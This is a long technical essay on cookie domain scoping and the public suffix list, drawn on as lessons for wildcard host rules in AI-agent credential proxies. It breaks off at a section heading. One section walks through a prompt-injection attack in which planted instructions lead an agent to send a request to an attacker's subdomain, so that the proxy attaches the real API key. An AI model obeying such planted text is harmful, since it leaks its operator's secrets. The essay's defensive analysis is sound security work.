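# Cookie domain scoping and the public suffix list as lessons for wildcard credential allowlists

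## How cookies and injected agent credentials are tied to host names

Programs use host names, such as api.example.com, to find servers on the internet and to decide which servers may receive a secret. Web browsers have done the latter since the 1990s with cookies, the small pieces of data that keep a user logged in to a website. Companies that run AI agents (language models that carry out tasks by running commands and calling other services) now do much the same with API keys, the strings of characters that identify a customer to an online service. A program called a credential proxy keeps the real key out of the agent's reach and adds it only to requests going to approved hosts.

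The safest entry in a list of approved hosts is one complete host name. But large services use many hosts, so browsers and many credential proxies also accept an entry that covers a whole family of names. A cookie can go to every host under example.com, and a wildcard rule such as `*.example.com` can do the same for an API key. This works well when one company controls every name under example.com, but if example.com belongs to a hosting company that gives subdomains to anybody who signs up, a stranger can get a name that the entry covers. Attackers exploited this weakness in cookies long before AI agents existed, and browser makers narrowed it in stages. Their mistakes and fixes can help decide what a wildcard rule for credentials should check.

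### Labels and control

Dots separate a domain name into labels, so api.example.com has three. In the 2024 glossary of naming terms from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF, the body behind most internet standards), Hoffman defines a domain name as an ordered list of labels, starting with the one farthest from the root of the naming system. A complete name ends with the root's label, which is empty and normally left out.

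Control passes along this list from right to left. The organisation that manages the root delegates com to a registry, which lets a customer register example.com. The customer can then create api.example.com, and any other name ending in .example.com, without asking the registry. ScoutDNS, a vendor of domain-name services, explains that authority passes only at the boundary between two labels. Each transfer involves only a parent domain and its child.

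The right-hand end of a host name shows who controls it. Whoever holds attacker.net can create api.example.com.attacker.net in a few seconds, so a program that needs to know whether a host belongs to the owner of example.com has to compare the names from the right.

The spelling of a host name does not show where the public suffix ends and a customer's own name begins. Under com, the customer's name begins at the second label from the right. Under co.uk it begins at the third, since unrelated parties register names such as example.co.uk. GitHub gives its users names such as alice.github.io, so github.io works like co.uk for this purpose, even though one company owns it. Names like com, co.uk and github.io are public suffixes, and browsers look them up in a community-maintained file called the public suffix list. A public suffix plus one more label is a registrable domain, the unit that one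 party controls.

### How a browser decides where a cookie goes

HTTP, the protocol browsers and web servers use to exchange requests and responses, retains almost no information from one request to the next. Servers use cookies to carry information between requests. *Cookies* (Bingler, West and Wilander, 2026), the current draft of the standard, gives an example in which a server puts the line `Set-Cookie: SID=31d4d96e407aad42` in a response. The browser stores the name and value, and sends `Cookie: SID=31d4d96e407aad42` with its later requests to that server. The value is a session identifier, a string the server uses to look up the user's login. A session cookie is a credential, even though the user never types it, because anyone who obtains it can usually present it from another computer and act as the user.

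A cookie set without a Domain attribute is a host-only cookie, which the browser returns only to the exact host that set it. The server can widen the scope by adding the attribute. A cookie with `Domain=site.example` is a domain cookie, which the browser returns to site.example and any host below it, such as www.site.example or www.corp.site.example. Host-only scope is the default in browsers that follow the draft, but Bingler and colleagues warn that some existing browsers treat a missing Domain attribute as if the server had named its own host, and so send the cookie to subdomains as well.

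The draft defines the comparison behind domain cookies exactly, under the name domain-match. A host matches a cookie's domain if the two are identical. It also matches if three things hold together:

- the host ends with the domain;
- the character just before that ending is a dot;
- the host is a name and not a numeric IP address.

www.site.example matches site.example. The host mysite.example does not, because the character before the shared ending is a "y". The dot matters a great deal, since anybody might register mysite.example. The condition on IP addresses is there because numeric addresses run the other way, with the most general part on the left, so that a common ending says nothing about a common owner.

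A browser first runs this test when a response tries to set a domain cookie. The host that sent the response must match the domain the cookie specifies. A server at foo.site.example may specify foo.site.example or site.example, but the browser rejects the cookie if it specifies a sibling, such as bar.site.example, or a child, such as baz.foo.site.example. The browser runs the test again before each request and attaches the cookie only if the destination matches the stored domain.

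Domain-match alone would let attacker.example set a cookie for all of `example`, since the name ends in .example. To prevent this, the browser checks the proposed domain against the public suffix list. If the domain is a public suffix, the browser ignores the cookie, unless the suffix is itself the host that sent the response, in which case the browser keeps the cookie as host-only. Bingler and colleagues apply this step to browsers that "reject" public suffixes, and they recommend an up-to-date list without strictly requiring one. The formal rules therefore leave browsers some room to omit or weaken this protection.

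A cookie's second scope, the Path attribute, limits it to part of a site. Under the path-match test, a request path matches if it is identical to the cookie's path, or if it begins with the cookie's path and that prefix ends with a slash or is followed by one. For example, a cookie path of `/docs` matches a request for `/docs/guide` but not `/docs-old`. If the server gives no path, the browser uses the directory of the page that set the cookie.

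Only the domain test is useful as a security boundary, although the path test looks similar. A browser accepts any path a server proposes, so a response to a request for `/foo/bar` can set a cookie for `/qux`. Scripts on one path can also sometimes read cookies meant for another. Bingler and colleagues tell site operators not to rely on paths to separate parties that distrust each other. A limit gives no protection against a server that can set it at will, and the Domain attribute would be equally weak if browsers did not check it.

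These rules come from a draft that is due to replace RFC 6265, the 2011 cookie standard (the IETF publishes its standards as numbered RFCs). The IETF's steering group, the IESG, announced in *Protocol Action* (2025) on 2 December 2025 that it had approved the draft as a Proposed Standard. At the end of November 2026 the draft still had no RFC number, and the IETF's *HTTP (httpbis)* page showed that it had been in the RFC Editor's queue for 361 days, with final approval pending. Mark Nottingham, who chairs the working group, told Hewitt (2025) on the group's mailing list that a further revision, the layered-cookies draft, would come next and was in effect a reorganisation of the text. That draft has since expired. The delay probably matters little in practice, because Bingler and colleagues set out to describe cookies as browsers and servers already use them.

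### One request through a credential proxy

An agent needs a credential to open a pull request or query a database. The obvious way to supply one is to put an API key in the environment where the agent runs, but then the agent and any code it runs there can read the key. A credential proxy avoids this. Docker's *Manage credentials*, a manual page for its agent sandboxes (isolated environments where an agent can run commands), describes the process in enough detail to follow a single request from start to finish.

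The operator first stores the real key on their own machine, outside the sandbox. They also specify a host (such as api.example.com), an environment variable (such as `API_KEY`), and the request header that should carry the key to the service. The entry naming the host is the host rule. Inside the sandbox, `API_KEY` contains only a placeholder, a generated string beginning with `sbx-cs-`.

The agent works without any information about this arrangement. It writes an ordinary request to api.example.com and puts the contents of `API_KEY` in the header. The request leaves the sandbox and reaches the proxy on the operator's machine, which checks the destination against the host rule. If the host matches and the placeholder is in the right header, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key and forwards the request, and the service receives a normal authenticated call. If the agent sends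 the request to a host that doesn't match the rule, the proxy leaves the placeholder in place, and that host receives a useless string.

Docker's proxy substitutes the key only over HTTPS, the encrypted form of HTTP, and never in the body of a request. It also masks the key if it appears in the response, in case the service repeats the request's headers in an error message. Docker acknowledges that this filter can miss a secret that the service has transformed or split up. The filter also can't protect a key sent to the wrong server, because that server already has the key by the time it responds.

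Other companies have built the same system but name its parts differently. OpenAI's *Shell*, the guide to a tool that lets models run commands, describes a helper process that applies the real value "only for approved destinations" while the model works with a name such as `$API_KEY`. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes keeping a placeholder in the sandbox and adding the real key to the request at the network boundary. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends this pattern for third-party credentials in general, regardless of who supplies the proxy.

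The destination is restricted because the agent may not be the one choosing it. Agents read web pages, emails and code written by strangers, who can hide instructions in them. An attack that gets the model to follow such instructions is called prompt injection. Deno, which sells sandboxes for AI-generated code, calls prompt injection followed by theft of secrets the most common attack path on AI systems, and offers placeholders as the way to block it. Placeholders stop the simplest version, in which the agent prints the key or posts it to the attacker's server.

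Giving the agent a placeholder instead of the real key does not stop it from sending a request with that placeholder to any address the attacker names. The proxy attaches the real key if and only if the address matches the host rule. If the rule is `api.example.com`, the attacker has to take over that host or find a way to make it return the key. But if the rule is `*.example.com` and customers can create their own subdomains of example.com, the attacker can sign up for attacker.example.com and get the injected agent to send one request there. That address matches the rule, so the proxy sends the attacker the real key, even though the agent never held it.

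The network allowlist is easy to confuse with the host rule. The allowlist determines which hosts the agent can reach, and the host rule determines which of those hosts receive a particular secret. OpenAI warns operators to allow only domains that attackers cannot use to receive stolen data, and this advice applies even more strongly to host rules. A narrow allowlist can make up for a broad host rule by blocking requests that would carry the key to other hosts. But an operator who writes `*.example.com` in the host rule may well write it in the allowlist too, and then the allowlist does not further limit where the key can go.

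### Who sets the scope, and what can go wrong

A server proposes a cookie's scope, and the browser checks it against the host that sent the response. The server can widen the scope to a parent domain of that host, but not to an unrelated site. A browser that uses the public suffix list also stops the widening at the registrable domain, so the server cannot set a cookie for all of com.

With a host rule, the operator writes the scope, and often nothing limits it. Anthropic offers two settings for stored credentials in its managed agents. Under "limited", the operator lists the permitted hosts. Under "unrestricted", only the agent's network policy limits which hosts can receive the secret. Some products add an approval step. OpenAI requires an administrator to approve domains for the whole organisation before a request can use them. Docker asks users to approve the domains that receive credentials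 when an add-on from outside its own collection requests them. This approval shows that a person agreed to a name, but it doesn't establish who else can obtain a name under it, and an administrator is no more likely than anyone else to know that from memory.

The public suffix check protects honest servers from their own mistakes as well as limiting hostile ones, which makes it relevant to credential proxies, whose operators have no reason to misuse the secrets they hold. A shop on a shared hosting domain might set its session cookie for the whole domain, out of carelessness or because a tutorial recommended it. Without the check, the browser would then send the shop's customers' session cookies to every other shop on that domain, where a malicious owner could find them in the server logs. An operator who writes too broad a wildcard rule is in much the same position as the careless shop.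 Whether the browsers' remedy also suits such operators has to be judged from the cases.

In the careless shop example, a broad scope sends a secret to more hosts than its owner intended, including one that belongs to somebody else. A broad scope can also let a sibling host plant a false value. In an example from Bingler and colleagues, the server at foo.site.example sets a cookie for site.example, perhaps overwriting one that bar.site.example had set for the same domain. The browser then sends the planted cookie to bar. The request includes only each cookie's name and value, not its scope or origin, so bar may be unable to tell the planted cookie from its own.

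Planting a cookie can be as damaging as stealing one. In session fixation, an attacker plants a session identifier they already know, waits for the victim to log in under it, and then uses it to enter the account. Signing the cookie's contents does not fully prevent this, because the attacker can obtain a genuine signed cookie from the site and plant that. Browsers offer one good defence, the `__Host-` name prefix. They accept a cookie with this prefix only if it is host-only and sent over a secure connection, so a sibling host cannot set one for another host.

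Theft of a secret is almost the same problem for credential proxies as for cookies, but planting one is much less of a problem. A cookie store accepts values from any server the browser visits, while a proxy of the kind described here takes its keys from the operator, and a host that receives a key cannot replace it. The exception is a proxy that also handles logins and keeps the tokens it gets back over the network, as Docker's can. Its operator has to consider which hosts can supply a token as well as which can receive one.

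## The early rule that counted dots in cookie domains

Netscape added cookies to its Navigator browser in 1994, years before anybody kept a public suffix list. Lou Montulli, the engineer who designed cookies, had to stop a server at one company from setting a cookie for all of .com, and the specification did this by counting the dots in the cookie's domain.

Netscape's *Persistent Client State HTTP Cookies* requires a cookie's Domain attribute to have at least two dots if it ends in com, edu, net, org, gov, mil or int, and at least three if it ends in any other top-level domain (the last label of a name). The dot at the front counts, so .com has one and .example.com has two. The third dot was for countries with public suffixes such as co.uk.

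| Proposed cookie domain | Dots | Dots needed | Result | Is the result right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .example.com | 2 | 2 | allowed | Yes, it has one owner |
| .example.co.uk | 3 | 3 | allowed | Yes, it has one owner |
| .co.uk | 2 | 3 | refused | Yes, unrelated companies share it |
| .lib.ma.us | 3 | 3 | allowed | No, separate Massachusetts libraries share it |
| .example.de | 2 | 3 | refused | No, it has one owner |
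| .example.info | 2 | 3 | refused | No, it has one owner |

Under this rule, the library at mln.lib.ma.us could set a cookie that browsers would also send to every other library under lib.ma.us. The rule was too strict for the German and .info sites. For example, www.example.info could set a cookie for itself but could not share it with forum.example.info.

The fixed set of seven looked safe at the time. Ullrich (2024) points out in *What is a "Top Level Domain"?* that RFC 1591, the 1994 document on how domain names are organised, has the same seven and calls further ones "extremely unlikely". In 2000, ICANN, the body that oversees top-level domains, announced seven more.

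Few .info sites can have suffered from the rule, though, because browsers did not enforce it as written. Yngve Pettersen of the browser company Opera makes this point in *Enhanced validation of domains for HTTP State Management Cookies using DNS* (2009), a proposal to the IETF. Pettersen adds that correct enforcement would have made domain cookies impossible in the many countries where people register names directly under the country code.

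### What the standards group debated

In December 1995 the IETF's HTTP working group formed a small sub-group to write a cookie standard. David Kristol of Bell Labs led it, and Montulli was a member. They kept Netscape's mechanism because browsers already used it, but they worried about the Domain attribute from the start.

Suppose biz.com runs a shop at shop.biz.com. The shop sets a `Customer` cookie for all of biz.com so that the payment server at pay.biz.com can read it. The browser will then also send the cookie to info.biz.com, which doesn't need it. The group called this leakage. Now suppose info.biz.com also sets a `Customer` cookie for all of biz.com, but uses it for something else. Each server overwrites the other's value, and whichever one the customer visits second gets a value it cannot use. Someone who controls attack.biz.com could cause the same disruption on purpose.

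All these hosts belong to one company, so a perfect test of ownership would not have helped. An API key with the host rule `*.biz.com` has the same problem. Even if no stranger can get a name under biz.com, the key can go to every server the company runs there, including the worst maintained.

The group did not require a stricter design, in which the server would send a cryptographically signed list of the hosts that should get the cookie back. In June 1996 Marc Solomon asked whether a server could simply list the hosts, and was told that this would make sharing too easy. Koen Holtman, who had pressed the group on privacy, wanted sharing to stay hard. Benjamin Franz replied that if sharing stayed hard, websites would share information by covert means that nobody could inspect. Holtman's objection has little force for credential proxies, because an operator who lists the hosts for an API key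 is restricting their own secret, and there is no reason to make that difficult.

### A tighter rule that still allowed co.uk

The sub-group's work became RFC 2109 in February 1997. Its successor, RFC 2965, is Kristol and Montulli's *HTTP State Management Mechanism* (2000). Both drop the list of special domains and put two conditions in its place:

- The cookie's domain must contain a dot besides the one at the front. This excludes .com. (RFC 2965 makes an exception for .local, which it uses for private networks.)
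- The host may have only one label more than the domain. x.foo.com can set a cookie for .foo.com, but y.x.foo.com cannot.

The limit of one extra label was stricter than anything in Netscape's text, but the rule was otherwise looser because it didn't require an extra dot for country domains. It therefore accepted .example.de and .example.info, as it should, but also .co.uk. If the server at example.co.uk proposes .co.uk, the domain has an inner dot and the host has only one extra label, so the browser accepts the cookie. The browser would reject the same cookie from www.example.co.uk, which has two extra labels, but whoever registers example.co.uk can run a server at that name. Pettersen identifies this hole in RFC 2965.

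Kristol saw that choosing a different number would not solve the problem. In January 1998 he described two cases on the group's mailing list. The hosts under example.com might all belong to one company that wants to share cookies among them. The hosts under mall.com might be separate shops, shop1.mall.com and shop2.mall.com, which should never see each other's cookies. The names look alike in both cases, and Kristol concluded that the group's attempt to infer administrative control from domain names was inherently flawed.

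Browser makers largely ignored both RFCs, mostly for reasons unrelated to domains. Internet Explorer misread cookies that carried RFC 2109's new attributes, and in one test returned `Max-Age=15552000` as if it were the cookie. RFC 2965 avoided the problem with a new header, `Set-Cookie2`, but websites and browser makers each had little reason to adopt it before the other did. Advertising networks also fought a provision that would have blocked their tracking cookies by default. The IETF conceded in its 2011 cookie standard that neither Netscape's specification nor the two RFCs described how cookies were actually used.

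### Air New Zealand and Yahoo Mail

Netscape tried the limit of one extra label. Its engineers' frank comments survive in a 1999 Mozilla bug report, slok00's *Cookie not set error*.

In October 1998, some visitors to Air New Zealand's website chose two cities on the flight schedule form, pressed a button and got the same form back. The engineers traced this to a cookie called `INTERSE` in the visitors' cookie files, set for .co.nz, apparently by another New Zealand site. Navigator sent it to the airline along with the airline's own session cookie. The airline's software expected only one cookie, so it failed to recognise the visitor and started a new session every time.

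A cookie set for a whole public suffix, like this one, is called a supercookie, a word also used for trackers that survive deletion. Netscape's three-dot rule should have blocked this cookie, but the engineers looked for code enforcing the rule and found none.

The problem became public two months later, when *Security Flaw in Cookies Implementation* (Lineham, 1998) reported that every version of Navigator and Internet Explorer that supported cookies appeared to be affected. Lineham also put up a demonstration web page, and Pardy (1998), in *lynx-dev cookie bug (not in lynx)*, copied part of it to the mailing list of the text browser Lynx. Lynx did better than the two larger browsers because it asked the user before accepting a cookie for .co.nz.

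The engineer who took over the bug doubted that the three-dot rule was worth enforcing. Schools in New York State had names under k12.ny.us, and .k12.ny.us has three dots, so the rule would still have allowed one school to set a cookie for all of them. He chose RFC 2109's limit of one extra label instead. He later called this a band-aid, because b.co.nz could still set a cookie for .co.nz.

Even this stopgap did not last. Yahoo Mail's servers, such as f5.mail.yahoo.com, set cookies for mail.yahoo.com and left out the leading dot. The new check counted the missing dot as an extra level and refused the cookies, which broke one of the most popular sites on the web. The engineers patched that case, decided the check still broke too many sites, and in February 1999 hid it behind a setting that was off by default. Lineham (1999), in *Navigator cookie security*, complained that Netscape had dropped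 the fix instead of telling Yahoo about the error.

When asked for comment in January 1999, Montulli said he had known about the problem since 1994 and that it had caused no serious trouble. He also warned that requiring the extra dot for country domains would break legitimate foreign sites. Lineham raised a similar difficulty on the security mailing list Bugtraq, asking how dot counting would handle companyname.de or a new ending such as .web.

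A well-written site can protect its cookies from this kind of theft by setting them for a domain narrower than .co.nz, but it can't avoid receiving cookies that other sites plant. Several of the engineers overlooked planted cookies and thought the matter was hardly a security problem, since a site that sets a cookie for .co.nz gives away its own data.

### Guessing from the length of labels

Johnston (2004), in *Multiple Browser Cookie Injection Vulnerabilities*, showed how a planted cookie could lead to session fixation between unrelated companies. An attacker registers attacker.ltd.uk and persuades a user to click a link to it. The site sets a session cookie for .ltd.uk, which the browser also sends to example.ltd.uk when the user logs in there. Johnston had a personal interest in the example because his employer, the security firm Westpoint, had its website at westpoint.ltd.uk.

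Johnston tested four browsers, and only Opera handled every case correctly. Firefox followed RFC 2965 on this point and accepted cookies even for .co.uk. Internet Explorer and Konqueror, the KDE desktop's browser, blocked .co.uk but accepted .ltd.uk, .nhs.uk and .police.uk.

Internet Explorer was guessing from the length of the labels. Microsoft's *Understanding Domain Names in Internet Explorer* sets out the procedure it had used since version 5. Leaving aside names with too few labels, the browser worked down these rules until one applied:

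1. If the name ends in .tv, the owner's domain is the last two labels.
2. If the last label has more than two letters, it is the last two labels.
3. If the second label from the right is com, edu, net, org, gov, mil or int, it is the last three.
4. If the name ends in .gr or .pl, it is the last two.
5. If the second label from the right has fewer than three letters, it is the last three.
6. Otherwise, it is the last two.

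Rule 2 handles example.info. Rule 5 protects co.uk because "co" is short, but ltd.uk falls under rule 6, so the browser treats it as one company's domain. Rule 5 also affects companies with short names. *Update to improve the top level domain list of Internet Explorer 8* records that the owners of x5.ru, dz.nl and em.dk could not set domain cookies in Internet Explorer until Microsoft added those domains to a list of exceptions. Microsoft admitted that its treatment of two-letter names was never perfect, but kept it for more than 15 years. *Interoperable top level domain name parsing comes to IE* reports that Microsoft finally replaced the procedure with the public suffix list in a preview of Windows 10.

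KDE went back to counting dots. It told Johnston that its fix was a list of 32 endings, including .uk, .nz and .au, that would need three dots. Domains with any other ending would need only two, which reversed Netscape's default. Bastian (2004) announced in *KDE Security Advisory* that version 3.3 was free of the flaw.

### Opera's DNS test

When a server proposed a cookie for a parent domain, Opera looked up that domain in the domain name system (DNS), which browsers already use to turn host names into numeric addresses. Opera accepted the cookie if the lookup returned an address and otherwise kept it as host-only.

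Pettersen argues that this should work because a registry seldom gives an address to a name like co.uk, which has no website. A company that shares cookies among several hosts usually gives its main domain an address, since many visitors leave off the "www". Pettersen would skip the test for the seven original generic domains, where ordinary rules were enough to stop a cookie for .com, and would limit browsers to one test per domain per day.

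In 2004, Mozilla's developers considered copying Opera's test, in the discussion under dwitte's *fix cookie domain checks to not allow .co.uk*. They disliked the delay that lookups would add, and they found that the test would reject exedo.nl, an ordinary domain without an address, and accept co.tv, a public suffix with a website advertising names for sale. Pettersen acknowledges both kinds of error and adds that the test cannot handle a domain shared by many website owners, which may well have an address because the company that owns it has a website too.

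Still, Opera's test did better than the others in Johnston's trial, and it did fairly little harm when it refused a good domain. The site kept a working cookie on one host, and the owner could restore sharing by adding an address.

The best evidence against any counting rule comes from the same Mozilla discussion, where a contributor explained how names worked under .jp. One company owned ntt.jp, while unrelated companies registered names under co.jp. Residents of Chiyoda, in Tokyo, could register names under chiyoda.tokyo.jp, but metro.tokyo.jp was a single government site. Both names have three labels and the same parent, but a domain-wide cookie is safe only under metro.tokyo.jp. You cannot tell who controls a name from its number of labels, so a credential proxy that counts the labels in a wildcard base has the same problem.

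The remaining option was to list the public suffixes. In 2009, two years after Mozilla began publishing such a list, Pettersen was still arguing that compiling one would take massive amounts of time and that it would never be complete.

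## How the public suffix list works and is kept up

After considering Opera's DNS test, Mozilla's developers decided to keep a list and filed a request titled "Need effective-TLD file" ("effective TLD", for effective top-level domain, is an older name for a public suffix). According to Mozilla's wiki page *Public Suffix List*, no algorithm could identify these suffixes because each registry sets its own registration policy. McQuistin, Snyder and colleagues (2023) collected the published versions of the file for *A First Look at the Privacy Harms of the Public Suffix List*, and the earliest they found dates from 22 March 2007.

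Pettersen's worry about the labour was reasonable. Mozilla dealt with it by asking every registry to maintain its own part of the file.

### What is in the file

The file is plain text with one entry per line. Lines that begin with two slashes are comments. M3AAWG's *Present and Future of the Public Suffix List* (2023), a report by an industry group that fights spam and other online abuse, gives examples of each kind of entry:

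- A plain entry, such as `co.uk`, makes that name a public suffix.
- A wildcard entry, such as `*.kawasaki.jp`, makes every name one label below kawasaki.jp a public suffix. The asterisk stands for exactly one label.
- An exception entry, such as `!city.kawasaki.jp`, exempts one name from a wildcard entry.

These entries let the file set the boundary at a different depth for each name, which a rule that only counts dots could not do. For example, unrelated parties in the Japanese city of Kawasaki register names one level further down than usual, while the city government alone controls city.kawasaki.jp.

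Readers who know credential proxies can easily misread the asterisk in the public suffix list. In a proxy's host rule, `*.example.com` means that every host under example.com may receive the key. In the list, `*.kawasaki.jp` means that each name directly under kawasaki.jp is a public suffix, so a program should assume that domains registered under the same suffix have different owners.

Comment lines split the file into two divisions. The ICANN division holds the top-level domains that ICANN's naming system recognises and the suffixes their registries run, such as `co.uk`. The private division holds suffixes that belong to ordinary domain owners. The difference depends on who delegated the name, not the kind of company. On Mozilla's bug tracker, somebody asked why `google` was in the ICANN division and `blogspot.com` in the private one when Google ran both. The answer was that ICANN had delegated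 `google` as a top-level domain, whereas Google had registered `blogspot.com` and submitted it to the list.

Private entries cover many kinds of businesses. M3AAWG mentions blog and web hosts, cloud providers such as Amazon, content delivery networks, companies that sell names under br.com or de.com, and makers of home routers that give each device a name. Mozilla's *Public Suffix List/Uses* explains that the list separates private entries from the rest because some programs need to tell them apart.

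A program that decides where to send a secret needs both the ICANN and private divisions of the list. If it reads only the ICANN division, it treats github.io as a registrable domain under io, so alice.github.io and bob.github.io appear to belong to one owner. Most shared parent domains that an agent's operator might put in a wildcard rule are in the private division.

### Looking up a name

The project publishes a lookup procedure along with the format. A contributor who signs as =JeffH (2014) copied both to a mailing list on cookies, under the title *publicsuffix.org/list/#specification*. The procedure runs as follows:

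1. Split the host name into labels and compare it with every entry, starting from the right. An entry matches if each of its labels equals the label in the same position in the host name. An asterisk matches any one label. A host name with fewer labels than the entry does not match.
2. If an exception entry matches, use it, and remove its leftmost label to get the public suffix.
3. If no exception matches, use the matching entry with the most labels. The part of the host name that it covers is the public suffix.
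4. If nothing matches at all, use the default rule, `*`, which makes the last label the public suffix.
5. Add the next label to the left of the public suffix. The result is the registrable domain.

| Host name | Matching entries | Public suffix | Registrable domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| www.example.com | `com` | com | example.com |
| www.example.co.uk | `uk`, `co.uk` | co.uk | example.co.uk |
| alice.github.io | `io`, `github.io` | github.io | alice.github.io |
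| www.city.kawasaki.jp | `jp`, `*.kawasaki.jp`, `!city.kawasaki.jp` | kawasaki.jp | city.kawasaki.jp |
| db.payments.corp | none | corp | payments.corp |

For www.example.co.uk, both `uk` and `co.uk` match, and the longer entry applies. If the file contained only `uk`, the registrable domain would be co.uk, and every company under it would be treated as one company.

The Kawasaki entries show why exceptions must take priority regardless of match length. `*.kawasaki.jp` and `!city.kawasaki.jp` have three labels each, so length cannot determine which one applies to city.kawasaki.jp. If the wildcard applied, city.kawasaki.jp would be a public suffix, and the city government could not share a cookie between www.city.kawasaki.jp and its other hosts. The wildcard does apply to example.saiwai.kawasaki.jp, where the public suffix is saiwai.kawasaki.jp and the registrable domain is the whole name.

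The last row is the least reliable. The volunteers who maintain the file don't know a company's internal names, so the result depends on how the company names its machines. Machines called db.payments.corp and api.payments.corp share a registrable domain, as they should. But wiki.corp and vault.corp each get a registrable domain of their own, so a program that uses the list will treat them as belonging to different owners. A name with only one label, such as localhost, has no registrable domain.

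Programs can also treat kawasaki.jp itself differently. Under a strict reading, `*.kawasaki.jp` does not match it because the name has one label too few, so `jp` is the only match and kawasaki.jp is a registrable domain. But a Chrome developer pointed out on Mozilla's bug tracker that Chrome and Firefox both stored a wildcard entry `*.foo` as `foo` with a flag attached, so neither browser could distinguish it from a plain entry for the same name. M3AAWG also warns that programs interpret wildcard and exception entries in different ways. Cookie libraries have had worse bugs, even with a correct copy of the file.

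### When a browser consults the list

A browser that follows the current cookie draft checks the list twice. The first check happens when a server tries to set a domain cookie. Bingler and colleagues added the second, which the 2011 standard lacked, and it happens just before the browser sends a cookie. If the cookie's domain is a public suffix, the browser leaves the cookie out of the request.

The browser should refuse to store such a cookie, but the added check also covers cookies stored before the list changed. Suppose a company gives its customers shops under shops.example and applies for an entry only after a year in business. During that year, a browser would accept a cookie that one shop set for shops.example and send it to all the other shops. If the cookie is still in the browser when the new entry arrives, the browser stops sending it, even though it has not expired.

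An operator's wildcard rule can go out of date in the same way. Suppose a credential proxy checks `*.shops.example` against the list only once, when the operator saves the rule. If the company that owns `shops.example` starts selling subdomains a month later, the proxy will keep sending the key to any of them. Checking the rule on each request would catch the change as soon as the proxy had an updated copy of the list.

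The company probably has a website at shops.example itself, and its server may set a login cookie with `Domain=shops.example`. Once the domain is on the list, a browser that rejected all cookies for public suffixes would prevent users from logging in to that site. The draft therefore makes an exception when the server's own host name is the suffix. The browser accepts the cookie but keeps it host-only, so it isn't sent to any customer's shop.

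The drawback is that the company can no longer share one login cookie between shops.example and billing.shops.example, because the browser now treats them as separate sites. The Public Suffix List project warns applicants on its front page that a badly formed entry can damage a website's cookies.

### Who maintains it

Mozilla started the list and hosts the published copy, but volunteers maintain the list on GitHub. M3AAWG counted only one or two volunteers in April 2023. They had no contract, no agreed response times and no plan for who would take over if they fell ill or lost interest. This is very little support for a file that nearly every web browser depends on, and M3AAWG asked the companies that use the list to help pay for it.

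M3AAWG also counted 9,087 entries. McQuistin and colleagues had counted 9,368 six months earlier, so the two groups may have counted slightly differently. By McQuistin and colleagues' count, the list began with 2,447 entries in 2007 and had 8,062 by 2017. One of the biggest jumps came in mid-2012, when the volunteers added about 1,600 entries for city-level names in Japan. In October 2022, 17% of the entries had a single label, most had two, and a quarter had three.

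A registry can change its own entries in the ICANN division, and the list's volunteers will also make changes based on public documents such as a registry's website. For the private division, they accept requests only from the domain's owner. The Public Suffix List's *Guidelines* describes the steps for requesting a change.

If the company behind shops.example wants an entry, it edits a copy of the file and submits the change as a pull request, GitHub's form for proposed edits. It must describe the business, explain why it needs the entry and give examples of how names should behave afterwards. It must then add a DNS text record at `_psl.shops.example` with a link to the pull request. Only somebody who controls the domain can publish that record, so the volunteers can check the request without trusting the sender. Automated tests check the syntax, and a volunteer reads the request and decides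 whether to accept it.

The domain must have at least two years left on its registration, since software can take a long time to pick up a change. The company must also leave the `_psl` record in place. The volunteers plan to treat a missing record as a sign that an entry is out of date. Since July 2024, they have also manually contacted some owners to ask whether they still need their entries.

The volunteers reject many requests. They generally decline test projects, short-lived projects and services that don't have thousands of users, because every entry adds to a file stored on perhaps hundreds of millions of devices. They also refuse services that turn IP addresses into domain names, so that 1-2-3-4.foo.tld points to 1.2.3.4, because the list describes who controls domain names and these services bring in the much looser control of IP addresses.

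That decision may be sound for browsers, but it matters to anyone who wants to use the list for credentials. The volunteers will not list a service like foo.tld, even though any stranger with a server already has a name under it. Small hosting companies may not qualify for the list, and large ones may never apply. A domain's presence on the list is therefore good evidence that unrelated parties can get names under it, but its absence is very weak evidence that they can't.

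### How long a change takes to arrive

Once a volunteer accepts a change, it appears in the copy on the Public Suffix List website within a day. The list usually changes a few times a week, and the project asks programs to download it no more than once a day. Software makers decide when their products pick up the change. Some operating systems include a copy of the list, so a change may have to wait for the next system update. The volunteers get so many requests to make browsers adopt changes faster that they wrote a section of the guidelines explaining that they can't.

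Even registries can find this frustrating. In *Browser Public suffixes list*, a 2022 exchange on a mailing list for DNS operators, someone who had got a top-level domain into Mozilla's list and Chrome wrote that they were "totally in the dark" about Safari. A year earlier, Burns (2021), in *PSL implementation stale*, had reported that one version of WebKit, the engine behind Safari, took its list from a library whose latest release was nine months old. (The report concerned a version that uses the curl networking library, and does not show that Safari had the same delay.)

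The registry was told that it probably had nothing to worry about, because browsers treat an unlisted top-level domain as a public suffix by default. This is correct if customers register names directly beneath that domain.

A hosting company gets no such help. If newhost.com starts giving subdomains to customers and a browser's copy of the list lacks the entry, the longest match is `com`, so the browser treats newhost.com as one owner's domain. An old copy therefore does the most harm in the private division, where it can lack the boundaries between customers.

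### The rush of 2021

In spring 2021, Facebook changed how it measured advertising because Apple was about to restrict how iPhone apps could track users. Merchants had to verify the domain where their customers made purchases. In *Facebook Pixel Domain Verification*, a thread on the support forum of the online form company Typeform, an employee passed on Facebook's announcement that it would use the public suffix list for this verification. A merchant with a page on a subdomain could then verify that subdomain as if it were a separately registered domain, if the parent domain was on the list.

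*Mozilla flooded with requests after Apple privacy changes hit Facebook* reports that store owners rushed to get their domains added to the list, and that its volunteers began to turn them away. One applicant asked for an entry covering the subdomains of accessoticketing.com. A maintainer looked for separate businesses under that domain and found none. In the Public Suffix List discussion of the request, the maintainer suggested that the subdomains were only for different countries and regions, and said the list was not a way to get more reporting out of Facebook.

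The same thing has happened at least twice since. The project's front page carries a 2023 notice for people who came because of Google's changes to its advertising service, and a 2025 notice for people trying to get around a limit on subdomains at the network company Cloudflare. In each case a large company had built the list into its product, and customers who ran into a restriction asked the volunteers to lift the restriction. In May 2026 the volunteers added that they would close any request whose author had altered or summarised the form, and told applicants not to paste it into a chatbot.

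An unsuitable entry would do limited harm to credential security. If the volunteers had accepted accessoticketing.com, a proxy that followed the list would have treated the company's own hosts as if they had separate owners, and might have withheld a key from a server that needed it. The operator would notice the failure and could fix it by adding the host's full name to the allowlist. A missing entry is worse, because the proxy can send a key to the wrong host without any visible error.

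### Old copies in real software

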